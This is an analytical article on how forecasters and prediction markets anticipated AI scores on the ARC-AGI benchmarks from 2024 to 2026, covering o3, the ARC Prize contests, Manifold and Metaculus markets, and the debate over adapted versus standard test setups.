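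*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by an OpenAI employee who did not work on the o-series models, also expresses awe at what colleagues had achieved. The employee was most impressed that o3 had solved the puzzles as text. In the post's example, a grey line divides each grid into two halves, and the solver has to fold the right half onto the left. A person looking at the coloured picture can see this almost at once. The model instead gets rows of digits, such as 0 0 0 4 5 4 4 0 0, where 5 is the grey line, and has to work out that this row becomes 0 0 4 4. The employee doubted that most people could solve the puzzle in that form.

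o3's success with text suggests that Chollet was right in June when he told Patel that reading the grids was not the obstacle, even though the score undermined his more famous prediction.

Greenblatt later admitted that he had not expected such a high score so soon. Other people were less surprised. After Patel's interview in June, one writer guessed online that the test would be solved soon because scores in mathematics and programming were rising so quickly. Another person said after the announcement that the Q* rumours had already led them to expect this kind of progress. These comments are weak evidence that anyone forecast the result, because the first gave no date or probability and the second was about when general intelligence would arrive.

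### What forecasters could have known

Within a year, ARC scores followed the pattern Patel had described in June, rising slowly and then sharply. On the day of the announcement, Knoop listed scores of 5% for GPT-4o, 21% for o1-preview, 32% for o1 at high effort, about 50% for o1 pro, and 76% and 87% for o3, as quoted by Interconnects. Patel's general pattern matched this rise much more closely than the line through the contest records did.

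The pattern doesn't give a date, though. Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 had only the first two models to go on. According to ARC Prize, GPT-4o, released in May, had scored 5% on the semi-private puzzles, and o1-preview, released in September, had scored 18%. (The 21% in Knoop's list matches o1-preview's score on the easier public set.) That was a gain of 13 points in four months. At that rate, OpenAI's models would reach 85% around June 2026, about a month before the Metaculus median. But the score had also multiplied by 3.6 in those four months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 85% in February 2025, only two months after o3 did.

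Both calculations use the same two scores, which don't favour either method. A score can't keep multiplying for long when the maximum is 100%, but on tests where scores rise sharply, a straight line rises too slowly through the middle of the range. A sensible forecaster might have given some weight to each and arrived at a date in 2025. That forecaster would have been less surprised than the Metaculus four, but would still have expected a wait of more than three months.

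The effect of extra computing was also publicly known. After OpenAI released o1-preview, ARC Prize pointed out that accuracy rises steadily each time the computing is multiplied, provided the search has some outside way to check its answers. It compared this with Greenblatt's program, which gained about 3 points each time the number of samples doubled. At that rate, going from 18% to 85% would take about 22 doublings, or roughly five million times as much computing, so nobody could have predicted o3's result this way without also predicting a much better model.

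The better model accounts for most of the jump. With only six samples per puzzle, o3-preview scored 75.7%, about 22 points above the previous best on the open leaderboard. Using 172 times as much computing added another 12 points and took o3 past 85%. The six-sample score was the bigger surprise, because forecasters could have expected the modest gain from each doubling of computing.

Progress in the contest was another clue. According to ARC Prize's review of 2024, Akyürek and colleagues made a model about six times as accurate by training it on each puzzle. The review also reports that programs that write out the rule solved different puzzles from programs that predict the answer grid directly, even when both had the same training data and architecture. Combining approaches therefore looked promising, and a large ensemble of contest entries scored 81% on the private puzzles, only four points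 below the threshold.

But this is weaker evidence than it looks. ARC Prize published the 81% alongside o3's score, so most forecasters could not have used it. Turning a combination of entries into a single program can also take years. The 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, and no single entry did as well until 2024. The 81% suggests that known methods could solve most of the puzzles by then, but not that anyone was about to put those methods together, and OpenAI reached 85% by a different route.

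ARC Prize also said in its December announcement that several large corporate laboratories had started internal work on ARC and that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on it. Readers could have inferred that somebody might be making progress in private. In November, Sam Altman had hinted on X that OpenAI might already have solved ARC-AGI, asking "in your heart do you believe we've solved that one or no?" He gave no score, so readers had to guess whether he was serious.

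In June, Chollet had unintentionally explained why outsiders might get little warning. He said the big laboratories had already tried the test, but "because they got bad results they didn't publish anything". If companies publish only good scores, outsiders see a long period of apparent failure and then a sudden success, even when scores have been rising steadily inside a company. A forecaster who accepted Chollet's account should have treated the lack of published results as weak evidence about what companies could do, and given more probability to a sudden jump. Anyone could have made this argument by the time Metaculus opened its question.

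Forecasters could therefore have foreseen the kind of system that succeeded, and they had good reasons to expect it before 2026. Of these reasons, only Altman's hint suggested that it would come as early as December 2024.

### Reasons to discount the score

The most common objection was cost, but forecasting when AI will be able to do something is different from forecasting when it will do it cheaply. Greenblatt argued in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the expensive version matters as an early warning. If AI can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, he wrote, it will probably be able to do it for far less within a few years.

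Matching o3's scores with far fewer tokens took about a year. In *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, Manifold traders bet on whether a model would match three of o3's best scores, including 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles, with no more than a million tokens per question. The market resolved as "yes" on 27 December 2025, two years before its deadline. It had only ten traders, and its description overstated o3's token use a hundredfold by giving the total for 100 puzzles as the figure for one. o3's larger run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, so a model still had to use at least 57 times fewer to stay within the limit.

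A more serious objection is that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 of ARC's public training puzzles. OpenAI staff said that these were a tiny fraction of the training material and that the company had not tuned the final model for the test. This was not cheating by the standard Chollet set in June, when he worried about training on millions of similar puzzles. Several contest entries had also used far more artificial practice material than o3 apparently did. Still, other commercial models on the leaderboard may not have been trained on any ARC puzzles, so the 300 puzzles may explain part of o3's lead over them, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

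The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 gives some idea of how well o3 does without this training. At medium effort, it scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles, far below o3-preview. But that almost exactly matched the open leaderboard's record from the 2024 contest, which Jeremy Berman had set with a program built for ARC, and o3 was a general-purpose product that needed no such program. That was impressive progress for a few months, though it would have surprised far fewer people than o3-preview's 87.5% did.

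If the Metaculus question had required a publicly available model, o3-preview would not have counted, and GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, would have settled the question on day 505, between the lower quartile and the median. A constant monthly chance gives a 39% probability of a result by then, and the log-normal curve gives 37%, so the four forecasters did well by this stricter standard. Their question had no such requirement, so o3-preview counts and the result was a surprise, but only because of that one unreleased system.

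In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell questioned what the score measures. She called o3's performance "quite amazing" and withdrew her description of its method as brute force, since the model generates its attempts intelligently. But she wanted to know whether it had learned ideas it could use elsewhere. She cited a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, when its performance collapsed. The network had learned which actions suited which patterns of pixels, without any general idea of a paddle or a ball. Mitchell proposed testing o3 on variations of the puzzles and on the same ideas in other settings.

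Chollet also wrote in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed that a system had some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, but was little evidence of how close that ability was to a person's. These are good reasons for caution about how intelligent o3 was, but they don't make the forecasts any more accurate, because the forecasters had been asked about a score.

### Whether Chollet was wrong about language models

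Chollet's June forecast was about "an LLM". After o3 passed 80%, he argued in ARC Prize's report that o3 was something more than earlier LLMs. In his view, earlier LLMs could only fetch stored programs, while o3 could combine what it knew into a new program for each puzzle. If he is right, GPT-4o's failure and o3's success both fit his theory, and he could say that no LLM in his sense of the term had passed 80%.

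Mitchell partly agreed, saying that "model" was a misnomer for a system that incorporates a language model along with other things. Willison also doubted that o3 still qualified as an LLM. Lambert disagreed. In Interconnects, he calculated from the reported cost that o3 had produced about 80 million tokens per puzzle. That was far too many for one answer, so people suspected an elaborate search. But ARC Prize had also reported 1,024 samples per puzzle, which works out to about 78,000 tokens per sample, a length that one language model could produce by itself. (ARC Prize's published token counts give about 55,000.) The final answer could then be the one that came up most often. Lambert added that OpenAI employees described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reasoning that leads to good results.

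Lambert's explanation is simpler and fits both the numbers and the timing. OpenAI announced o3 only three months after o1-preview, which would have left little time to build a new kind of system. But his explanation doesn't completely refute Chollet's, because a language model might learn to search for a new rule within its written reasoning by proposing one, checking it against the examples and trying again. The employee's account in *Beating ARC the hard way* describes o3 doing this. Lambert would call that a language model and Chollet would call it program search, and both could be right.

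Chollet had drawn the distinction before the o3 result. When Patel suggested in June that companies would add deliberate reasoning to large models fairly easily, Chollet replied that this was not just a technical detail: "It is everything." He also said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. He later accepted o3 as an example, although the 300 training puzzles were an obvious reason not to.

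But Patel had asked about the largest language model that would exist in a year, and had said in the same conversation that companies might train such models to reason. Listeners would have expected a model like o3 to count. By that reading, the forecast was wrong, and OpenAI needed only half the time allowed. On the semi-private puzzles, though, only the larger run reached the 80% mark, while the six-sample run scored 75.7%.

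Chollet's broader claim, that making the models of 2019 to 2023 larger would not solve the test, held up much better. GPT-4o still scored 5%, and the big gains came from training models to reason before they answered. But he misjudged how long that step would take. He had treated it as the hard part of intelligence, which nobody had built yet. Patel's friends expected it to be fairly straightforward, and their view was the better guide to when models would reach 85%.

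## Forecasts for the grand prize after o3, 2025 to 2026

o3-preview left the grand prize unclaimed, and three months later the prize became much harder to win. The 2025 contest, which ran from 26 March to 3 November, replaced the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with those of ARC-AGI-2, on which the o3 that OpenAI released in April scored under 3%. The threshold stayed at 85%. If several teams passed it, up to five of them would share the money, according to ARC Prize.

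Market descriptions on Manifold put the computing limit at about $0.42 per puzzle, but they count only the 120 private puzzles. Each run also covers 120 semi-private puzzles, so the limit is about $0.21 per puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that an open model called Qwen3.8-27B can write about 21 million tokens in twelve hours on the contest's four graphics processors, or 62,000 for each grid that the entry has to fill in. That is enough for one long attempt at every grid, but not for a second of the same length. The total is about 88,000 tokens per puzzle, roughly a quarter of what o3-preview used on easier puzzles in the smaller of its two runs.

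### Markets on the old puzzles and the new

In 2024, traders in Pfau's market worried about which puzzles would count. By late 2025 the market's title specified "v1, 2024 dataset", so only the older puzzles counted. The rules of another market with the same deadline specified ARC-AGI-2 "or an officially designated successor".

At one point in 2024, Pfau's market stood at 53% and the other at 57%. On a single day late in 2025, Manifold showed them at 7% and 5%. Pfau's market fell even though AI had become far better at the old puzzles, because an open program good enough to score 85% on them no longer had a contest to enter. The new puzzles did have a contest, but they were too hard for the programs in it, so the other market fell too.

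| Manifold market | Puzzles that counted | Price of "yes" | Prize won in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 (Pfau) | ARC-AGI-1 | 49% in December 2024, 7% in late 2025 | No |
| Before January 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 or a successor | 9% in November 2025, 5% in another late reading | No |
| Before January 2027 | ARC-AGI-2 or a successor | 35% and 55% in late 2025, 46% in February 2026, 45% in June 2026 | Yes, on 4 December 2026 |
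| Before 2030 | ARC-AGI-2 or a successor | 81% | Yes, on 4 December 2026 |

The 9% in November 2025 was too high, because contest entries closed on the 3rd and the best scored 24%. A trader who bought "no" at 0.91 would have made about 10% in under two months with almost no risk. The market had 78 traders, and evidently few of them were still paying attention. A reply in Manifold's comments, apparently from the market's creator, explained that the original closing date was a year early because people were meant to predict a year ahead.

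The long-range prices also deserve little trust. On the page for Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before 2030?*, which had 51 traders, one user admitted to making bad trades in quiet markets to annoy people who play Predictle, a guessing game based on Manifold's prices. The user may have been joking, but the market was small enough for such trades to distort the price. The staff market on the date of the prize, which had 28 traders, implied a chance of about 99% by 2030, while the price in the separate 2030 market implied 81%. The two markets had differed by almost the same amount in 2024, and traders had not closed the gap. The staff market's prices also still implied a 0.8% chance of a win in 2024, which was no longer possible.

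### A bet on the wrong event

In July 2025, one trader lost confidence in a bet on ARC-AGI-2 after reading the rules, and explained the mistake on an online forum. The trader had started from a theory that forecasters are too slow to expect high scores on AI tests, because they judge the gap between 30% and 80% by how impressive a person would have to be to get each score, rather than by how AI systems improve. The trader argued that once models can do some of a test, the rest tends to follow as companies do more of the same. The trader therefore suggested finding hard tests on which AI already scored above 10% and betting on faster progress than the market expected, and ARC-AGI-2 seemed the obvious choice.

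After placing the bet, the trader noticed that the market's price had not moved earlier that month, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, which did well on ARC-AGI-2. That seemed suspicious, so the trader read the details. The trader sold after learning that the market was about the contest, which neither Grok 4 nor any better commercial model could enter.

If an open entry had a 10% chance of reaching 85% by the deadline and commercial models had a 60% chance, someone who confused the two events would pay up to 0.60 for a share worth 0.10. In a small market, a few such buyers can raise the price a long way, and it stays high until better-informed traders bet against them or the buyers notice their error. The other traders in this market had apparently read the rules, since the price did not move after good news about a commercial model.

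The theory turned out to be right about commercial models, and later about the contest too. After an open entry scored 24% in November 2025, a forecaster following the same rule of thumb would have bought "yes" in the market for the end of 2026. Anyone who did so at 35% or even 55% was right.

### Forecasts of the 2025 scores

Forecasters predicted the 2025 scores much more accurately than the previous year's. The first of two questions, Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), asked about the top of the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August. When it closed on 1 August, the median of its 124 forecasters was 23.95%, with quartiles of 21.96% and 26.68%. They gave a score above 30% an 8.7% chance.

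The second question, on Good Judgment Open, was about the first prize winner, as in 2024. It drew just 17 forecasters.

| Accuracy of the first prize winner | Final forecast |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2% |
| From 15% to just under 20% | 13% |
| From 20% to just under 30% (correct) | 54% |
| From 30% to just under 45% | 28% |
| From 45% to just under 85% | 3% |
| 85% or more | 1% |

ARC Prize (2025) announced in December that NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, had won with a score of 24.03%. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about the same as the year before, and the grand prize again went unclaimed.

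Metaculus' median is within a tenth of a point of the winning score, but this is partly luck. The question was about the semi-private puzzles in August, and NVARC won on the private ones in November. The forecasters could also see the leaderboard with a month to go, so they mainly had to guess how much scores would rise in August. The forecast did get the general level right, as it gave little reason to expect an entry near 85% that year.

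Good Judgment Open's 2025 forecast had a Brier score of about 0.31 over the question's eight ranges, where an even spread would have scored 0.88. In 2024 the crowd had scored 1.84, after overlooking the rule that winners must publish their code. The 2025 question included a warning that a disqualified entry's score would not count. The forecasters also spread their bets more, putting 15% below the correct range and 32% above it. There were so few forecasters that it is hard to tell whether they had learned from 2024 or were just less sure. The 2025 result was easier to forecast in one respect, because all the winners published their code.

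NVARC's method was an improved version of the one that won in 2024. The team generated many artificial puzzles, trained a small language model of 4 billion parameters on them, and kept training it on each new puzzle during the test. ARC Prize put the cost at about 20 cents per puzzle, almost exactly the contest's real allowance.

### Expectations for 2026

When the founders announced those results, they wrote that the accuracy gap between the contest and the grand prize was now mainly an engineering problem, while the efficiency gap still needed science and new ideas. Commercial systems had reached 54% by then, but at about $30 a puzzle, some 140 times what a contest entry could spend.

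The founders gave no probability for 2026, but traders did in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*. Its price was 55% in mid-December 2025, 46% in February and 45% in June. In 2024, when traders may have been thinking of the old puzzles, prices for a win by the end of 2026 had ranged from 58% to 78%.

With about eight months left, one trader (probably a bot, judging by the robot symbol on its order) argued in detail for "no" and put the chance of "yes" at 12%. It said that the best contest entry was 61 points short of the threshold, and that even commercial models, which were not bound by the contest's spending limit, had topped out at about 77%. It added that ARC-AGI-1 had lasted for years and that ARC-AGI-2 was harder by design. It also took the launch of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the organisers expected the grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 to stay unclaimed.

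The first point was the strongest. The 2025 contest took a little over seven months to get from near zero to 24%, and the 2026 contest would last just as long. At the same pace it would end at about 48%. But the launch of ARC-AGI-3 proves little, because organisers who expected ARC-AGI-2 to be solved soon would also want a replacement ready. The 77% score could just as easily have encouraged a buyer, since commercial models had risen to it from under 3% in about a year, and open models usually follow them. GPT-5.2's results on the old puzzles had also shown that costs were falling fast enough to make a 140-fold saving conceivable.

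The trader also did not mention the market's unusual rules. They required a score of 85%, but if the organisers changed that threshold, the market would resolve as "yes" on the first binding public commitment to pay the grand prize. A March 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* came close to making such a commitment. It said that the grand prize would go to the top score, with $500,000 guaranteed, because this was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. Under a literal reading of the rules, the conditions for "yes" might have been met before anyone had entered the contest.

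A trader who agreed that the chance of an 85% score was 12% could still have valued "yes" at 0.45 if she also thought that, without such a score, there was a chance of about 37% that the market's creator would count a guaranteed payout for a lower score as a "yes" (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.375 = 0.45). Few traders seem to have considered this, since the price was 46% in February, before the guarantee, and 45% in June.

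The organisers later divided the money differently. The updated rules on ARC Prize's site listed $275,000 for progress prizes, $275,000 for the grand prize and a $150,000 bonus, and set a target of 85% on the private set.

### The 2026 contest and the first grand prize

Submissions closed on 2 November 2026, and the results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the technology site Paktechstan, that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI grand prize. The four teams shared the $150,000 bonus, and Chen won about $450,000 in total, including an award for a paper.

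The standard error for a score at this level on 120 puzzles is about 2.6 points. Chen's score was more than two standard errors above the threshold, so there is little doubt about the result. o3-preview's score had been less than one standard error above it.

By their written rules, both of the open Manifold markets on ARC-AGI-2 should therefore resolve as "yes", the one for January 2027 with less than four weeks to spare. Its traders had put the probability near 50% for most of a year, which is a respectable forecast for something that happened so close to the deadline. The trader at 12% had given the outcome about a quarter of the market's June probability. Events with a 12% chance do happen, so this doesn't prove bad judgment, but the trader's argument had relied heavily on the past pace of the contest.

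The contest's pace had changed because contestants put in more effort and had better tools. The two Kaggle contests of 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, about six times as many of each as in 2025. Contestants also had much better open models to start from. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open language model as separate agents, each of which writes and tests programs for a puzzle. Another agent then inspects their work and revises the answers. Greenblatt used a similar method with GPT-4o in 2024, but the newer model is far more capable and needs far fewer attempts.

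Fitting the model into the contest's hardware was a large part of the work. Its 176 billion parameters would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four graphics processors hold 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, known as experts, and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would take up only about 66 gigabytes. Further training then helped recover some of the lost accuracy. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than to any single component.

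That account doesn't fit the founders' view that efficiency would need science and new ideas. Compression, careful use of memory and a better open model are mostly engineering, and within a year at least one team had used them to pass 85% on the public leaderboard. Results from very small models fit the founders' view better. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score with a model about fifty times larger. So new ideas were also making the contest's programs more efficient, though this score was still 49 points below the 85% threshold.

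### The prize that is still open

ARC-AGI-3 has a separate grand prize of $700,000, which nobody won in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the prize goes to the first eligible entry to score 100%, and the money carries over to the next annual contest if no entry does. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Chen came second.

Tufa Labs had also led at the end of June, when ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first of two mid-contest prizes. Its program let a small open model write and run Python code while it played. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to better models and to showing the model the board as a picture. If that is right, contest scores on ARC-AGI-3 should keep rising as companies release better open models, even if contestants contribute few ideas.

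The ARC-AGI-2 result may still be a poor guide to this prize. Chen could fail almost 9% of the puzzles and win comfortably, but the ARC-AGI-3 prize requires a score of 100%, so playing a single level clumsily is enough to lose the $700,000.

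## Forecasts for frontier models on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 2025 to 2026

Forecasts of how commercial models would do on ARC-AGI-2, outside the prize contest, began before the test was released. On the day OpenAI announced o3, ARC Prize wrote that early trials of the new puzzles suggested o3 might score under 30% on them, even with the larger computing budget, while a smart person would still score over 95% without practice.

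The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort. The organisers were right that the new puzzles would be much harder for AI, but their forecast allowed for a score ten times as high and was for o3-preview, a stronger model than the one released. Their estimate for people is harder to check because it was for smart people, while the 60% from the official tests is an average across participants.

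When ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March 2025, the organisers' median estimate of its lifespan was 24 months, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), a summary of an interview with Knoop. That would have kept the test useful until March 2027.

### Three months, and then the end of 2025

Manifold's market *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* would resolve "yes" if the foundation announced a new test in 2025 and the best AI score in the next three months was less than half the human level. The market's creator took the human level to be 60%, so AI systems had to stay below 30%, however much computing they used. In April 2025, "yes" traded at 82%, with 28 traders.

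That price was, if anything, too low. With o3 at 3%, some system had to gain 27 points by 24 June for "No" to win, and none came close. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% in November, and TBPN Digest describes Gemini 3's results as roughly double the previous best from a frontier model. "Yes" had therefore met its conditions by late June. A later copy of the Manifold page shows a price of 88%, with just one more trader.

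The traders disagreed more about the rest of the year. One thought that AI might reach 50% by the end of 2025. Another offered to bet against this at about even odds, and would have lost. On 5 December ARC Prize reported a verified score of 54% for a program by the startup Poetiq. The program has Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, checks it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

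On the same day, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved "no" because it covered only the contest, where the winner had scored 24%. A trader who correctly predicted how fast AI was improving could still have lost the bet.

In spring 2025, a sceptic of rapid AI progress wrote on an online forum that it would be no surprise if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The top score on that date was 54%. The forecast came with no probability, so it deserves only modest credit, and it was nearly wrong. If it was about any published score, it failed, because by 25 December Poetiq had reported 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, at under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

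### How quickly the scores rose in 2026

The table combines scores from several accounts. Those from June 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium effort | 3% |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq's program, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| By 16 February 2026 | New version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
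| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| 2 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The record passed 60% in the first seven weeks of 2026, and some model passed 85% by 9 June at the latest. Deep Think's February score missed 85% by about half a puzzle out of 120. The score's standard error is about 3 points, so for practical purposes Deep Think had already reached the threshold. Whether the endpoint is February or June, the test lasted much less than the estimated 24 months.

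Knoop also told interviewers in November 2025 that he had wrongly assumed any system able to solve half of ARC-AGI-2 would solve practically all of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 was making good progress on ARC-AGI-2 while still failing dozens of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with mistakes that people would quickly notice. Later scores also count against his assumption. In July 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 52.6% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 87.2% on ARC-AGI-1.

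Part of the rise may reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is correct for ARC. The organisers concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. They believed this was helping models solve both versions, but could not tell how much it helped or whether the companies had done it on purpose. The forecasts are still judged on the scores, but anyone who predicted those scores from general reasoning ability alone would probably have guessed too low.

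### A bet on 90% by April 2026

Some traders in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which had a deadline at the end of March 2026, missed the jump to 84.6%. In mid-February the price of "yes" rose from about 30% to 60%, while a bot kept buying "no". It posted that the record was 54%, that the remaining puzzles were the hardest, and that a fair price was about 5%. It attributed the rising price to speculation, not new information. Another user called it a "stupid bot" and pointed to Deep Think's score. The bot then raised its estimate to 40% and sold some of its shares.

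Then the traders argued about what counted as a model. Confluence Labs, a startup, had reported 97.9% on the public puzzles with a program that ran a Gemini model many times. The market's creator ruled that the question allowed general-purpose tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, but not a program built for ARC. One trader objected that Claude Code also splits work among several copies of a model. Another sold at a loss and complained that the question had changed. The creator offered to pay that trader the difference.

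In early March a bot put the best single-model scores at 30 to 50%, estimated a 12% chance of "yes", and bought "no" again. Its estimate left out the 84.6% score from three weeks earlier. The Manifold price was 32% around 7 March and 18% on 24 March.

No model is known to have passed 90% in time. GPT-5.6 is the earliest model above 90% in ARC Prize's table, which begins in June. The bots therefore favored the correct outcome but relied on wrong facts. Their point about the hardest puzzles had some merit, though, since the record took about ten weeks to rise from 54% to 84.6% and then nearly five months to pass 90%.

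### What people expected of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 and announced that people scored 100% and the best AI 0.26% (ARC Prize (2026)). The organisers had reason to expect the benchmark to last. When making ARC-AGI-2, they had to discard some puzzles that were too hard for people or too easy for AI. Knoop said in November 2025 that with the new games, the gap between people and AI was widening as the design progressed. The founders also thought the games would require new ideas.

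Before the launch, they also expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. The scoring rule penalises extra actions heavily.

Three small Manifold markets give numerical forecasts from the following months. Most of the discussion in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* was about what "human" meant. The creator required a score at or above the test makers' human baseline, which was 100%. Some traders apparently had an average person in mind. One trader offered to bet Ṁ5,000 on "no" at a price as low as 60%, and another gave "yes" less than a 1% chance. The market price was 16% around early May.

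One trader played a game to see how strict the scoring was. The trader finished its eight levels in 469 actions, compared with 577 for the human baseline, but scored only 76.6%. At the time, beating the baseline on a level earned no extra credit, so using fewer actions on some levels could not make up for using more on others.

ARC Prize changed this rule in April, when it also switched to the median player as the baseline. A level can now earn up to 115%, so a strong level can offset a weaker one. The changes raised scores by only about half a point, but they came after people had placed bets. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was annoyed and would have preferred to keep the original rules, but only ARC Prize could calculate scores under them, because it doesn't publish the detailed results from the hidden games.

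In mid-June, traders in that market gave the following chances of a verified score of 50%:

- 15% before July 2026
- 52% before January 2027
- 81% before July 2027

The 15% was too high for an event that had to happen within about two weeks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, still scored below 1% when ARC Prize analyzed their play. But the forecast for the end of the year was good. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. If we spread the probability evenly between July and January, traders had given about a 28% chance to a result that early, so it was a mild surprise, much smaller than the one o3 gave the Metaculus forecasters.

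Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* also had the right favourite in about early May, with OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%. Its creator worried about a program that scored about 80% on the public games using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with fairly simple software around it. If such programs counted, the result might depend on who submitted one for testing first. The creator leaned towards excluding them, but admitted having argued the opposite in a similar market.

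Another trader pointed out that the public games are much easier than the hidden ones, but the 80% was probably still the best early sign of what was coming. It suggested that existing models could work out many of the games if they had a better way to keep track of what had happened.

### Two setups for the same model

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the software that runs the test sends the model a new request for each one, so the score depends heavily on what information the model retains between requests. Suppose a player discovers on move 10 that pressing a green button turns a distant arm, and on move 60 that arm is blocking the exit. If the player has forgotten what the button does, it has to find out again, which uses extra actions and lowers the score.

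ARC Prize's standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way. OpenAI then ran the test with two settings it uses in its own products and described the effect in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official software had cut off the oldest part.

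OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that its official scores used the same setup for all models to make the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results from both the standard setup and an adapted version, which it calls the "provider adapter" and whose results it labels separately.

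ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how large the difference can be. The costs in the table are for whole runs, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
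| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapted setup, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, and it cost less because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. With the standard setup, it did better with no extra reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that isn't reasoning privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which it keeps.

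Astra also disproved the organisers' prediction about efficiency. At maximum effort with the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize observed that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

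*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by The Next Web, criticised OpenAI for announcing an "AGI era" based on the higher score. ARC Prize considers both scores informative. It believes a future general intelligence should need only the standard setup, while the adapted setup shows what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

The gap had not closed by the end of the year. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%.

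### Which score settles a forecast

People who wrote questions about ARC-AGI-3 in the spring could not have known there would be two official answers. How much this matters depends on the threshold in each question.

| Event on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches 50% | Early September 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| A model reaches 85% | Not by 4 December 2026 | Early September 2026 |
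| A model reaches the human baseline of 100% | Not by 4 December 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

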